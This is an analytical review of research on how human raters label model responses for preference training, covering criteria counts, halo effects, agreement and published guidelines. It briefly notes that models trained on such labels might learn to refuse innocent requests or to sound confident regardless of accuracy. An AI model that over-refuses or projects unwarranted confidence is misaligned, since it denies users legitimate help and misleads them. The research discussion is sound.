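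The review's summary is too negative about the experiment with examiners, who found scoring seven dimensions modestly harder than scoring two. Tavares's thesis reports that they rated the demands of the task, on a nine-point scale, at an average of 6.1 with seven dimensions and 5.2 with two. For effort, the averages were 6.1 and 5.4. Both differences were statistically significant.

They were less aware of how much they missed. Examiners used another nine-point scale, from under 20% to over 90%, to estimate what share of the relevant behaviours they had identified. Those with seven dimensions averaged 5.1, around the middle of the scale, but they had identified only about a quarter of the relevant behaviours on the two dimensions that the researchers checked. This agrees with Payne's findings on overconfidence.

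The benefit of a shorter form has other possible explanations. Paravattil and Wilby suggest that raters with fewer dimensions may interpret a performance in more similar ways. Tavares suggests that raters using a seven-dimension form may have to divide competence in a way that doesn't match how they normally think about it. The raters who couldn't decide which dimension a behaviour belonged to are some evidence for this.

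The remedy depends on the cause. If raters are overloaded, more time or fewer items per hour should help. If the criteria overlap or feel unnatural, more time may not help much, and the developer would do better to rewrite or merge them. Training could help in either case, although Paravattil and Wilby describe a study by Aidan Byrne and colleagues in which a training session improved neither accuracy nor measured workload. But one session is a weak test of training, and these raters used a checklist.

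### The halo effect

Adding dimensions can also produce more scores without much more information. A rater impressed by a response's fluent style may also rate it highly for accuracy. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities were too closely correlated to be independent judgements.

Tavares cites reviews finding that clinical raters' scores tend to collapse into about two dimensions, even when the form has more. On his own scale, scores for history gathering and procedural skill correlated at 0.66, so they shared about 44% of their variation. He chose this pair partly because its correlation was relatively low.

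Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, since a well-trained paramedic is likely to be good at both skills. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare six scores from one rater with six scores from several raters. A general impression can tie together one rater's scores, but it can't spread to raters who never speak to each other. In the experiment with divided forms, Tavares and colleagues measured how closely the dimensions moved together and found 0.74 when one rater scored all six and 0.82 when three raters scored two each. A strong halo effect would have produced the opposite pattern. However, random error also weakens the relationship between scores, so extra noise on the longer form may have concealed a halo effect.

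The longer form did not increase the effect among the examiners either. The corresponding figure for the two shared dimensions was 0.39 with seven dimensions and 0.40 with two. Halo may depend more on who does the rating. In *Assessor type, number of distinguishable dimension categories, and assessment centre construct validity*, Sagie and Magnezy found that psychologists' ratings of job candidates reflected all the dimensions on the form, while managers' ratings fitted a different model.

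In preference labelling, the halo effect matters most when a developer collects a separate score for each criterion and treats the scores as separate evidence. If most raters are impressed by the same fluent style, they will score fluent responses too high on accuracy, and adding more raters will not correct the bias. A developer can check for this by planting factual errors in well-written responses and writing correct answers in clumsy prose. If the accuracy scores track the quality of the prose, they are not an independent measure of accuracy.

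## What studies of preference labelling show about multiple criteria

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of human raters different numbers of criteria, such as two, five or ten, and has every group compare the same pairs of model responses. Such an experiment would directly test how many criteria raters can weigh, using planted errors and repeated pairs to show which group's labels were best. One may still exist, because researchers often report tests of labelling methods in a few lines of a paper about something else.

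*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) varied the number of qualities judged at once, but the judge was GPT-4. Tiredness and boredom could limit human raters, but they don't affect a language model in the same way.

To choose between six criteria and eight, a developer would need to know how much agreement or accuracy changes with each added criterion. Other studies can't show this, but they can show whether people still agree when a form is long, whether naming the criteria helps, and whether raters distinguish between the criteria.

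Raters can reach moderate agreement even on a long form. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 crowd workers compared pairs of user interfaces generated by language models, judging seven dimensions as well as overall quality. Fleiss' kappa was 0.525, higher than the 0.428 that Lv and colleagues' experts reached with one overall choice. But Lv's pairs were close, while the interfaces came from different methods and may have been easier to tell apart. No group judged the same interfaces on a shorter form, so the kappa shows only that seven dimensions can be workable.

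Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have a similar problem. In the early releases, raters scored each response on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.), raters recorded an overall preference instead. The prompts, responses and raters also changed, so comparing agreement across the releases can't isolate the effect of dropping the five scores.

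### Scoring five criteria before choosing

The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment in *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), a paper mainly about building reward models. Quan tested whether people, like language models, do better when they work through intermediate steps before answering.

Quan randomly split 200 pairs of responses to writing tasks into two groups. Three raters ranked the first group directly. For the second group, raters first scored five criteria (fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, and logic) and then gave an overall preference. Quan measured how often two raters agreed, on average.

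Raters agreed more on the separate criteria than they did when ranking directly. They also agreed more on their final overall preferences, by about five percentage points, and giving the extra scores slowed them down by only about 10%.

Raters with five named criteria agreed better than raters with none, which seems to contradict the worry about long guidelines. But raters given no criteria still have some in mind when they rank two texts directly, and they may differ about what those are. Quan varied how many criteria the form named and how many scores it required, not how many qualities matter. The experiment also compared five criteria with none, so it can't show what happens when a list grows from five to ten.

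The gain could easily be due to chance. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement was around 70%, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so the data would fit anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 14. To detect a five-point gain reliably, Quan would have needed roughly 680 pairs in each group, with three raters on every pair. Three people are also too few to represent raters in general.

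If the gain is real, one possible cause is that raters worked 10% more slowly and so spent about 11% longer on each pair, which might have raised agreement by itself. Another is that the list taught them a shared standard. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) suggests how much instructions can matter. In pilot rounds, raters of responses about images raised doubts that the images couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers revised the instructions, unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%. That is nearly three times Quan's gain, although practice between rounds may explain some of the rise.

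Raters may also feel bound by their own scores. A rater who has just scored response A higher on four of five criteria will find it awkward to choose B, even if B is better on the criterion that matters most. The overall preference then becomes a count of the criteria each response wins, which would raise agreement but could make the labels less valid.

A third group that saw the list of five criteria but didn't have to score them could help separate these explanations. If its raters agreed as well as those who did the scoring, the benefit would come from the list, and developers could skip the scores.

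Quan attributes the small loss of speed to raters spending most of their time understanding the query and the responses. That supports the earlier argument that reading takes about as long for ten criteria as for two. However, raters can judge all five of Quan's criteria from the text alone. Checking a citation or running code would take much longer, so the 10% figure is a poor estimate of the time added by including accuracy on a form.

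### Why raters agree more on each criterion than overall

Errors on individual criteria matter more when the criteria conflict, even if the rater combines them perfectly, so higher agreement on single criteria doesn't show that raters are bad at combining them.

Suppose two raters compare responses on five criteria, and each chooses the response that wins on more of them. If their errors are independent and they agree on each criterion 80% of the time, each rater is right about 89% of the time on each criterion.

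| How the five criteria really divide | Two raters agree overall |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 89% |
| 3 to 2 | 63% |

The raters' errors mostly cancel out when all the criteria favour the same response, and overall agreement is higher than agreement on any one criterion. When the criteria split three to two, one mistake can reverse the result, and overall agreement drops well below 80%. These raters never get tired or forget a criterion, so their disagreement comes entirely from small errors on pairs where the criteria conflict.

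Quan's raters may therefore have agreed less on overall preferences because the criteria conflicted in many pairs. Earlier studies put agreement in preference data generally at 60% to 75%, and Quan similarly attributes this low agreement to one response often being better in one respect and worse in another. If so, removing criteria from the form would help little unless it also removed the conflict.

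### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Long lists may also fail because raters don't keep the criteria apart. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
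- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

Crowd workers marked whether each kind of error appeared in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. The texts summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Different crowd workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

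Six of the ten kinds counted. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much less effect. It would be easy to conclude that people can weigh about six criteria, but the other four errors each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, and the method has trouble detecting rare errors. Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression, which sets weak effects to exactly 0. In its usual form, an error that is unrelated to the others gets no weight unless its effect on the score is larger than

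α / (q(1 − q))

where q is the share of texts containing the error and α is a penalty, which the researchers set to 0.01. For an error in 10% of texts, the threshold is 0.11 points on the five-point scale. For an error in 1% of texts it is about one point, and for one in 0.5% it is about two. Raters could have marked harmful texts down by a full point without harm receiving any weight. The researchers themselves expect that harm and poor grammar would lower scores if they were more common.

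The low weight on factual errors is better evidence of a problem, since these errors were common enough to matter. But mistakes in the error labels may explain part of the low weight. If the first group of raters missed many false statements, some texts marked as accurate would be inaccurate, which would shrink the gap in overall scores between texts marked accurate and those marked inaccurate. This effect could be large, because raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind.

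Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Both criteria were on the same list, which suggests that the kind of criterion matters regardless of the list's length. The researchers point out that anyone can see a refusal, while checking facts takes work. But the gap probably exaggerates the difference, because AC1 can overstate agreement when nearly every label is the same, just as kappa can understate it. In a follow-up experiment, raters marked 3.5% of ordinary responses as refusals. Two raters who each marked 3.5% of responses at random would have an AC1 of about 0.93. Raters clearly did recognize refusals, since their marks predicted other people's scores, but the AC1 of 0.94 is weak evidence of that.

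### Whether raters keep the criteria apart

Hosking and colleagues checked that raters were paying attention by sometimes showing them a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these texts below the ones beside them more than 97% of the time. They also correctly marked the texts as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, but did not rate them as more repetitive or worse formatted.

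But raters also marked the misplaced texts as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Neither should depend on the request, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of it. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a low first opinion of the whole text influenced these judgments.

The halo effect appeared in two criteria that take effort to check, but not in three that a reader can mostly judge at a glance. This pattern suggests that raters rely on a general impression when they can't readily see the answer. Overlap between criteria could also explain part of it, because a description of the wrong product looks false to someone who has just read about the right one. The examiners in the paramedic experiments had the same trouble deciding which dimension a behaviour belonged to.

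The follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence that raters use one quality to judge another. The researchers added hidden instructions that made models write in a confident or cautious tone, or in complex or simple language. Crowd workers marked seven kinds of error in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each kind. Even with refusals excluded, the crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more of them in confident texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

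The form included a direct question about factual errors, but raters still seem to have inferred the answer from tone. This supports the earlier concern that masking can persist even after a criterion is added to the list. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks aren't a perfect standard, but that knowledge alone seems unlikely to have produced opposite errors for cautious and ordinary texts.

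Confident texts also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better texts may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that raters reward tone for its own sake. Together with the missed errors, though, it suggests that a reward model trained on such scores could teach a language model to sound confident.

Neither experiment shows whether a shorter list would have helped. Raters might have caught more false statements if they had looked only for factual errors, as the paramedic raters noticed more when they rated two dimensions instead of seven. Or they might have trusted confident texts just as much, because checking facts is tedious even when raters have no other task. A researcher could test this by giving one group of raters only the question about facts.

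### Disagreement with only one question

Raters would disagree on some labels even if a guideline had only one criterion. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured this disagreement with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic published. The students judged quality, which the researchers deliberately left undefined. In one format, students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither and recorded how much better the chosen response was. Two students judged each pair, and the same students used both formats at different times.

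| Comparison | Same preference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two raters, preferences worked out from scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| One rater's choice and the same rater's scores | 60% | 0.50 |

Direct choices were no more reliable than scores overall, although comparisons are often collected because they are expected to be more reliable. Kappa was 0.43 for choices and 0.48 for scores on the full measures, which included how much better or worse each response was.

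More surprisingly, the last row shows that a student's choice matched their own scores 60% of the time and another student's choice 59% of the time. The gap in kappa is larger because kappa treats a tie as closer to A or B than A and B are to each other. Even so, changing the format changed judgements nearly as much as changing the person did. Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency, since the students judged the two formats on separate occasions. But it is a reason for caution about applying the paramedic experiments, where examiners scored one performance at a time, to raters who choose between two responses.

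Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether certain pairs are always hard to judge. They counted a pair as ambiguous in a given format if the two students' answers differed by at least three points. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the two sets were identical. They conclude from this and a weak correlation that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the pair.

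The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.11 to 0.15, so the pairs matter to some extent. But with only two students per pair, luck also affects which pairs show a large disagreement. If slightly under half the pairs were equally ambiguous in both formats, and the two students disagreed widely on a quarter of those in each format and never on the rest, the overlap would be 0.25 even though the format made no difference. To separate luck from the effect of the format, the students would have had to repeat one format unchanged.

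Developers can remove some disagreement by discarding pairs on which raters differ. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped ambiguous pairs, kappa for the choices rose from 0.43 to 0.72. The rise is partly circular, since discarding disagreements necessarily increases agreement. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one response much better. Both filters probably remove many pairs in which the criteria conflict. The remaining labels look cleaner but contain less information about how to weigh accuracy against tone, which is what a developer with several criteria needs to learn.

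### Conflicting scores from the same rater

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a preference. People will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

Researchers compared the scores that each person gave to pairs of near-duplicate items in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model responses. They counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs.

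That median probably understates PRISM's consistency. It gives a rater with one pair as much influence as a rater with 20, and a rater with one pair can only have a conflict rate of 0% or 100%. Only 136 of all 683 pairs (19.9%) had conflicting scores, and this pooled rate is a better guide to how often a score fails to repeat.

In 44 of the conflicts, the person had scored exactly the same prompt and response each time. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, people could reasonably interpret the response in different ways. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

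The second kind of conflict could become more common as a guideline grows, because more criteria give a rater more possible reasons to change their mind. A rater might think of fairness on Monday and directness on Tuesday, for example. But a written list could also remind them of both every time. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary the number of criteria, so we can't tell from their data which effect is stronger.

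Ratings can be inconsistent even when raters judge only one criterion. For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it. If labels collected under a guideline with eight criteria are this inconsistent, the seven additional criteria may not be the cause.

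Less consistent raters also gave lower ratings for harm, by about 13 points on average. The researchers conclude that the errors tend to go in one direction, so averaging may not remove them. But the scale could create part of this pattern, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but it is unknown whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

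Repeated items can't show that raters understand a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Replacing "helpful" with three criteria would lengthen the guideline but might improve agreement, which could explain Quan's result. One vague criterion may take more interpretation than three precise ones, so the number of criteria is a poor measure of how much a rater has to work out.

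### Displays that leave less to remember

Developers can also keep all the criteria and change what raters see. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested a display that breaks two long responses into individual claims. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how it works. A language model extracts the factual claims from each response, and the display links related claims and puts keywords between them. A rater can select a keyword to see what each response claims about it, and can switch back to the full text before choosing a response.

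To compare what two essays claim about a drug's side effects in ordinary text, a rater has to find one passage, remember it and look for the other. The display puts the passages side by side, so the rater can compare them point by point, as the customer in Goh and Stevens's café compares price with price.

In an experiment with 160 crowd workers, the display raised accuracy by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds to each comparison. It helped more when workers were less certain, which makes sense if they were struggling to keep track of the differences.

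Whether the display is worth the extra time depends on how long a comparison takes without it. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If raters' errors are independent and the developer averages over many labels, each label at 75% is worth about 1.75 labels at 70%. The display would then save time overall whenever a comparison without it takes longer than about 24 seconds, which it usually will for long responses. This calculation leaves out the cost of building the display and extracting the claims.

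Time is also a confound, as it was for Quan. Raters who spent 18 more seconds with the plain text might have become more accurate too. Because the display is built around factual claims, it may draw attention away from tone, layout and safety unless raters go back to the full text. If the language model omits a false claim when it splits a response into claims, a rater who relies on the list will miss the error. The experiment shows a display can improve choices, but raters with many criteria might gain less from one designed mainly for comparing content.

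*FARPLS* (2024) tried a broader version of the same idea with people comparing the movements of a robot arm. After finding out which criteria and features people cared about, the researchers built a labelling system that shows those features and selected frames from each movement, prompts people as they work, and gives them feedback in stages. People labelled significantly more consistently with it.

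The system showed people more criteria and still made them more consistent, so a longer list doesn't necessarily make labels noisier. But *FARPLS* combined several changes, and the feedback or the prompts may have improved consistency more than the display of features did. A computer can also measure and show features of a robot's movement, much as a conjoint table shows a candidate's party, but nobody can yet calculate whether an essay is well reasoned. If a display showed only what a computer can measure, such as length and reading level, raters might give those features too much weight, as Slovic's view of displays implies.

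## How labelling guidelines limit, rank and order the criteria

Most developers use written instructions, rather than special displays, to make the rater's task manageable. Between 2020 and 2023, teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their instructions in enough detail to compare. Each team had raters finish with one overall judgement, but the teams handled conflicts between criteria very differently.

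### Five guidelines from 2020 to 2023

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Their instructions list six criteria, each defined by a question: essence (is the summary a good representation of the post?), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Criteria nearer the top of the list count for more, but raters had no fixed rule for trading one off against another and were expected to learn how through practice and feedback.

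Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, collected comparisons of answers that a model had written after searching the web. Raters considered five things in descending order of priority:

- whether the answer contains unsupported information
- whether it answers the core question
- whether it adds other helpful information
- how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
- how much irrelevant information it contains

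Raters were to follow this order only roughly, and irrelevant information could move up the list in extreme cases.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three criteria for OpenAI's InstructGPT models: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from labels based on nearly the reverse of the priorities the team said it really cared about. The team explained that putting harmlessness first in training would require models to refuse some requests, but that different applications carry different risks and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

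The published evaluation instructions also include an exception for responses that are much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless. Raters were to prefer these unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes two separate collections of preference labels at Anthropic. Raters talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one collection, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The team mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

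For *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta also had raters compare responses under either a helpfulness guideline or a safety guideline, partly because separating the two let the team give more specific guidance on each.

| Guideline | Criteria | Definitions | When criteria conflict | Separate scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6 | One question each | Higher criteria count for more | None before choosing | 72% |
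| Nakano and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Rough order of priority | Before choosing, mostly optional | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, evaluation | 3 | Yes, with examples | Truthful and harmless usually come first | Before ranking | 73% and 77%, two groups |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful and honest, or harmful | Mostly left to raters | Separate collections | None before choosing | 63%, raters with researchers |
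| Touvron and colleagues | Helpful, or safe | Separate guidelines | Separate collections | Safety label, for safety only | Higher when responses differ more |

Agreement was about 73% with three, five and six criteria. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the number of criteria is unimportant. Nakano's raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison, and the team counted half an agreement when one label was a tie and the other a preference. Ouyang's raters ranked several responses at once.

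Selection may also have raised some of these figures, since the Stiennon and Ouyang teams chose raters partly for agreeing with researchers. But raters in Ouyang's second group, who skipped the screening test, agreed with each other more often (77.3%) than the screened raters did (72.6%), so selection probably isn't the main explanation.

Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is the lowest, but it is weak evidence that undefined criteria cause disagreement. Bai and colleagues picked raters for the quality of their writing and conversations, not for agreement. They also found that choosing between responses became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so raters who took on difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

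### How much of current practice is public

These guidelines are several years old, and developers have published little about what they use now. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published instructions is still the 2022 InstructGPT document.

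*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, finds that Meta's descriptions of its data checks remain vague. For Llama 3, Meta reported removing pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. For Llama 4, the survey quotes only a general statement that classifiers help select good prompts and responses. An outsider cannot learn from either description how a rater should weigh a factual error against a better explanation.

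Recent research datasets show only part of newer practice, and commercial instructions may be quite different. The instructions for these datasets range from no named criteria, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, to the four factors that Lv's experts combined.

### Short lists and what their definitions contain

A short list gives raters fewer headings to remember, but each heading can cover a lot. Ouyang's three criteria come with 13 examples of good behaviour, including writing clearly, correcting a false premise in the question and not promoting illegal activity. Raters may come to treat "harmless" as a single chunk, in Cowan's sense, but only after they learn what it covers.

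Conflicts can also occur within one criterion. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) names three primary criteria. The first, coverage, penalises a summary both for leaving out important information and for including small details. A longer summary may leave out less important information but include more small details, so a rater must still make a trade-off.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave raters even shorter instructions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Raters picked the best of several news summaries using brief tests, such as whether a summary makes sense on its own. In the same project, researchers and raters agreed 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Chance agreement is below 50% when there are several options, so this figure can't be compared with those in the table.

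A developer can instead make the list longer and each question easier. Ouyang's raters first judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required them to speculate too much about how someone would use it. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. The experiment with 20-item and 40-item medical checklists suggests that simple questions like these may add little burden.

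Nakano and colleagues made accuracy easier to judge by asking raters only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. This saves raters a great deal of research, but a claim backed by a reliable source can still be false.

### A strict order of priority

When guidelines put the criteria in a strict order, the shortcut of judging by the most important criterion becomes a rule, and raters use lower criteria only to break ties. They no longer have to weigh criteria against each other, but this may not save much time, because the first criterion is often accuracy, which takes the longest to check.

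A strict order also gives the lower criteria very little influence. Suppose a guideline ranks five criteria, and 30% of response pairs tie on each one, independently of the others. The first criterion then decides 70% of pairs, the second 21%, the third about 6% and the fifth about 0.6%. A reward model trained on these labels would learn little about the fifth criterion.

None of the five guidelines is this strict. Stiennon's order describes weights, Nakano's is approximate, and Ouyang's has an exception. Exceptions preserve some of the trade-off, but they can produce inconsistent labels. Suppose "slightly less truthful" means one point lower and "much more helpful" means at least three points higher:

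| Response | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 8 | 8 |

If the task isn't high-stakes, Y beats X under the exception, and Z beats Y. But Z is two points less truthful than X, so the exception doesn't apply and X beats Z. Manzini and Mariotti's rule can produce the same kind of cycle. Raters who rank all three responses together can't record a cycle, so their ranking has to contradict one of the three comparisons, and different raters may contradict different ones.

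### A threshold before anything else counts

A threshold sets a minimum standard on one criterion, and raters ignore further differences on it once both responses meet that standard. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar rule for ranking a model's continuations of text that might already be rude or offensive. If all the continuations were plausible, raters were to rank the less toxic ones higher, even if a more toxic one was slightly more plausible.

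A threshold turns a question of degree into a simpler pass-or-fail question, but raters have to know where the line is. Here the instructions were confusing because 1 on the plausibility scale meant "not at all plausible", 4 meant somewhat plausible and 7 meant excellent, yet an example gave two plausible continuations a score of 2. Raters who put the line in different places would rank the same continuations differently.

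A safety threshold also can't decide between two responses that are both safe or both unsafe. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. The threshold alone would settle only the remaining 18%, in which the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. For the other pairs, raters need another criterion, or at least a way to judge which of two unsafe responses is worse. These raters were writing prompts to provoke unsafe responses, so the shares would be different for ordinary questions.

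Touvron and colleagues also excluded every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that safer responses would also be the ones people preferred. In effect, they applied a safety threshold after the raters had finished. This keeps some bad labels out of training, but it also hides how often raters chose the unsafe response, which would help show whether they had understood the guideline.

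### Scoring before choosing

Nakano's procedure has raters work in a set order. They read the first answer and its references, rate how trustworthy the sources are, and mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is. After doing the same for the second answer, they compare the two on support, relevance and coherence, then choose the more useful answer overall. This splits the task into many small judgements, so raters don't have to keep them all in mind.

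The extra steps take time. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step on only 10% of tasks, and on the rest they had to make only the final choice. If tasks were assigned to the full procedure at random, comparing agreement between the two groups of tasks would be a good test of whether the extra steps help. In Quan's small experiment, agreement rose when raters scored first, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

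The intermediate scores had little direct use in training. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of them as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons. Any benefit from the steps probably came from better final choices.

Developers can also control what raters see first. Stiennon's raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first and already knew what the summary was supposed to mean. Similarly, preference raters could judge whether an explanation is clear before they see the correct answer.

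### Ties and unsure answers

A rater who finds two responses equally good must choose almost at random unless the form offers another option. Nakano's form let raters mark two responses "equally good", and the team trained the reward model to treat these pairs as even. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to give ties to responses of similar quality. Bai's raters instead marked near-ties with one of the weakest preferences on the scale, and the team left out comparisons marked with the weakest one.

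Meta's raters always had to choose one response, but could call it "negligibly better" or say they were unsure. A rater who answered "negligibly better" may have checked both responses carefully and found no difference, while an unsure rater may not have been able to follow either. The developer might discard the first rater's pair of responses but send the second's to a specialist.

Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted raters' choices 80.7% of the time when they marked one response "significantly better" for helpfulness, but only 54.7% of the time, barely above chance, when they marked it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Labels on these close pairs may be nearly random, but they may still be useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was more accurate when they kept low-confidence labels than when they removed them.

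Dropping uncertain labels also tends to remove pairs in which the criteria conflict, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's filter probably did. If raters can easily avoid a decision, tired raters may also do so just to save effort.

### Worked examples and undefined criteria

Examples can show raters how to resolve a conflict that is hard to describe in general terms. In one example from Bai's detailed instructions, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that invents a price of $317 is rated terrible. One that says only that it can't search the internet and so can't help is good, and one that also gives a rough estimate is better. Raters can see from this that a curt, honest answer is better than an invented one that looks helpful.

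Examples don't guarantee that raters will check, however. In the same instructions, raters were warned that the model often makes up websites and were asked to check its claims. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Checking a link takes seconds, so this is good evidence that naming and illustrating a criterion may not change the labels.

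Discussion may raise agreement more than written examples do. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that many disagreements aren't fixed differences in taste. It doesn't prove that the researchers' judgement improved, because some of the higher agreement may come from one researcher deferring to another.

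Guidelines can also leave criteria undefined for good reasons. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Nakano and colleagues gave much shorter instructions to a separate group of raters who compared the model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, because their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want. But they point out that this makes it harder to know why raters chose one answer over another.

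### A curt answer against a friendly one

Suppose a user asks who first landed on the Moon, and when. Response A is "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, 20 July 1969." Response B gives the same names and date in a friendly paragraph that explains the mission, but adds that the two men spent three days on the surface. They actually spent less than one. A rater who notices the error might score the responses like this:

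| Response | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The label depends on the rule:

| Rule | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Strict priority, accuracy first | A |
| Strict priority, helpfulness first | B |
| Accuracy of at least 7, then helpfulness | B |
| Accuracy of at least 9, then helpfulness | A |
| Free weighing, accuracy counts three times as much as each other criterion | B, 41 to 38 |
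| Free weighing, accuracy counts six times as much | A, 68 to 65 |

Under free weighing, the label switches when accuracy counts 4.5 times as much as each of the other criteria. Two careful raters can therefore agree on every score and still choose different responses. The threshold rule has a similar problem if the guideline doesn't state the threshold.

Ouyang's evaluation rules would probably favour B if the rater considers it "much more helpful", since the question isn't high-stakes and the error is minor. If B had made a small mistake about the dose of a medicine, A would win. Under Nakano's rules, if B supports the three days with a source that the rater trusts, the claim counts as supported and B wins for its additional information. Without such a source, A wins on the first criterion.

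If the rater misses the error, the two responses tie on accuracy and B wins under every rule in the table.

### Who should settle the trade-off

One objection to strict rules is that they raise agreement by discarding real trade-offs. If accuracy always comes first, raters would agree almost perfectly that a brief, correct answer beats an excellent explanation with one trivial slip. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to weight accuracy very heavily. The language model might then learn to say as little as possible, since a short answer has fewer places to go wrong, and few users would want such answers.

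Without a rule for weighing coverage against accuracy, the trade-off depends on who is rating. Stiennon and colleagues give a real example. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress without a mother, and worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

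The team usually collected only one label per comparison, so the recorded preference for a pair like this would depend on which rater got it. A strict rule could have made all seven raters agree, but the summary they chose would depend on the rule. Putting essence first, as in Stiennon's list, favours the first summary, while putting accuracy first favours the second. Higher agreement therefore wouldn't show that the developer had chosen the right rule.

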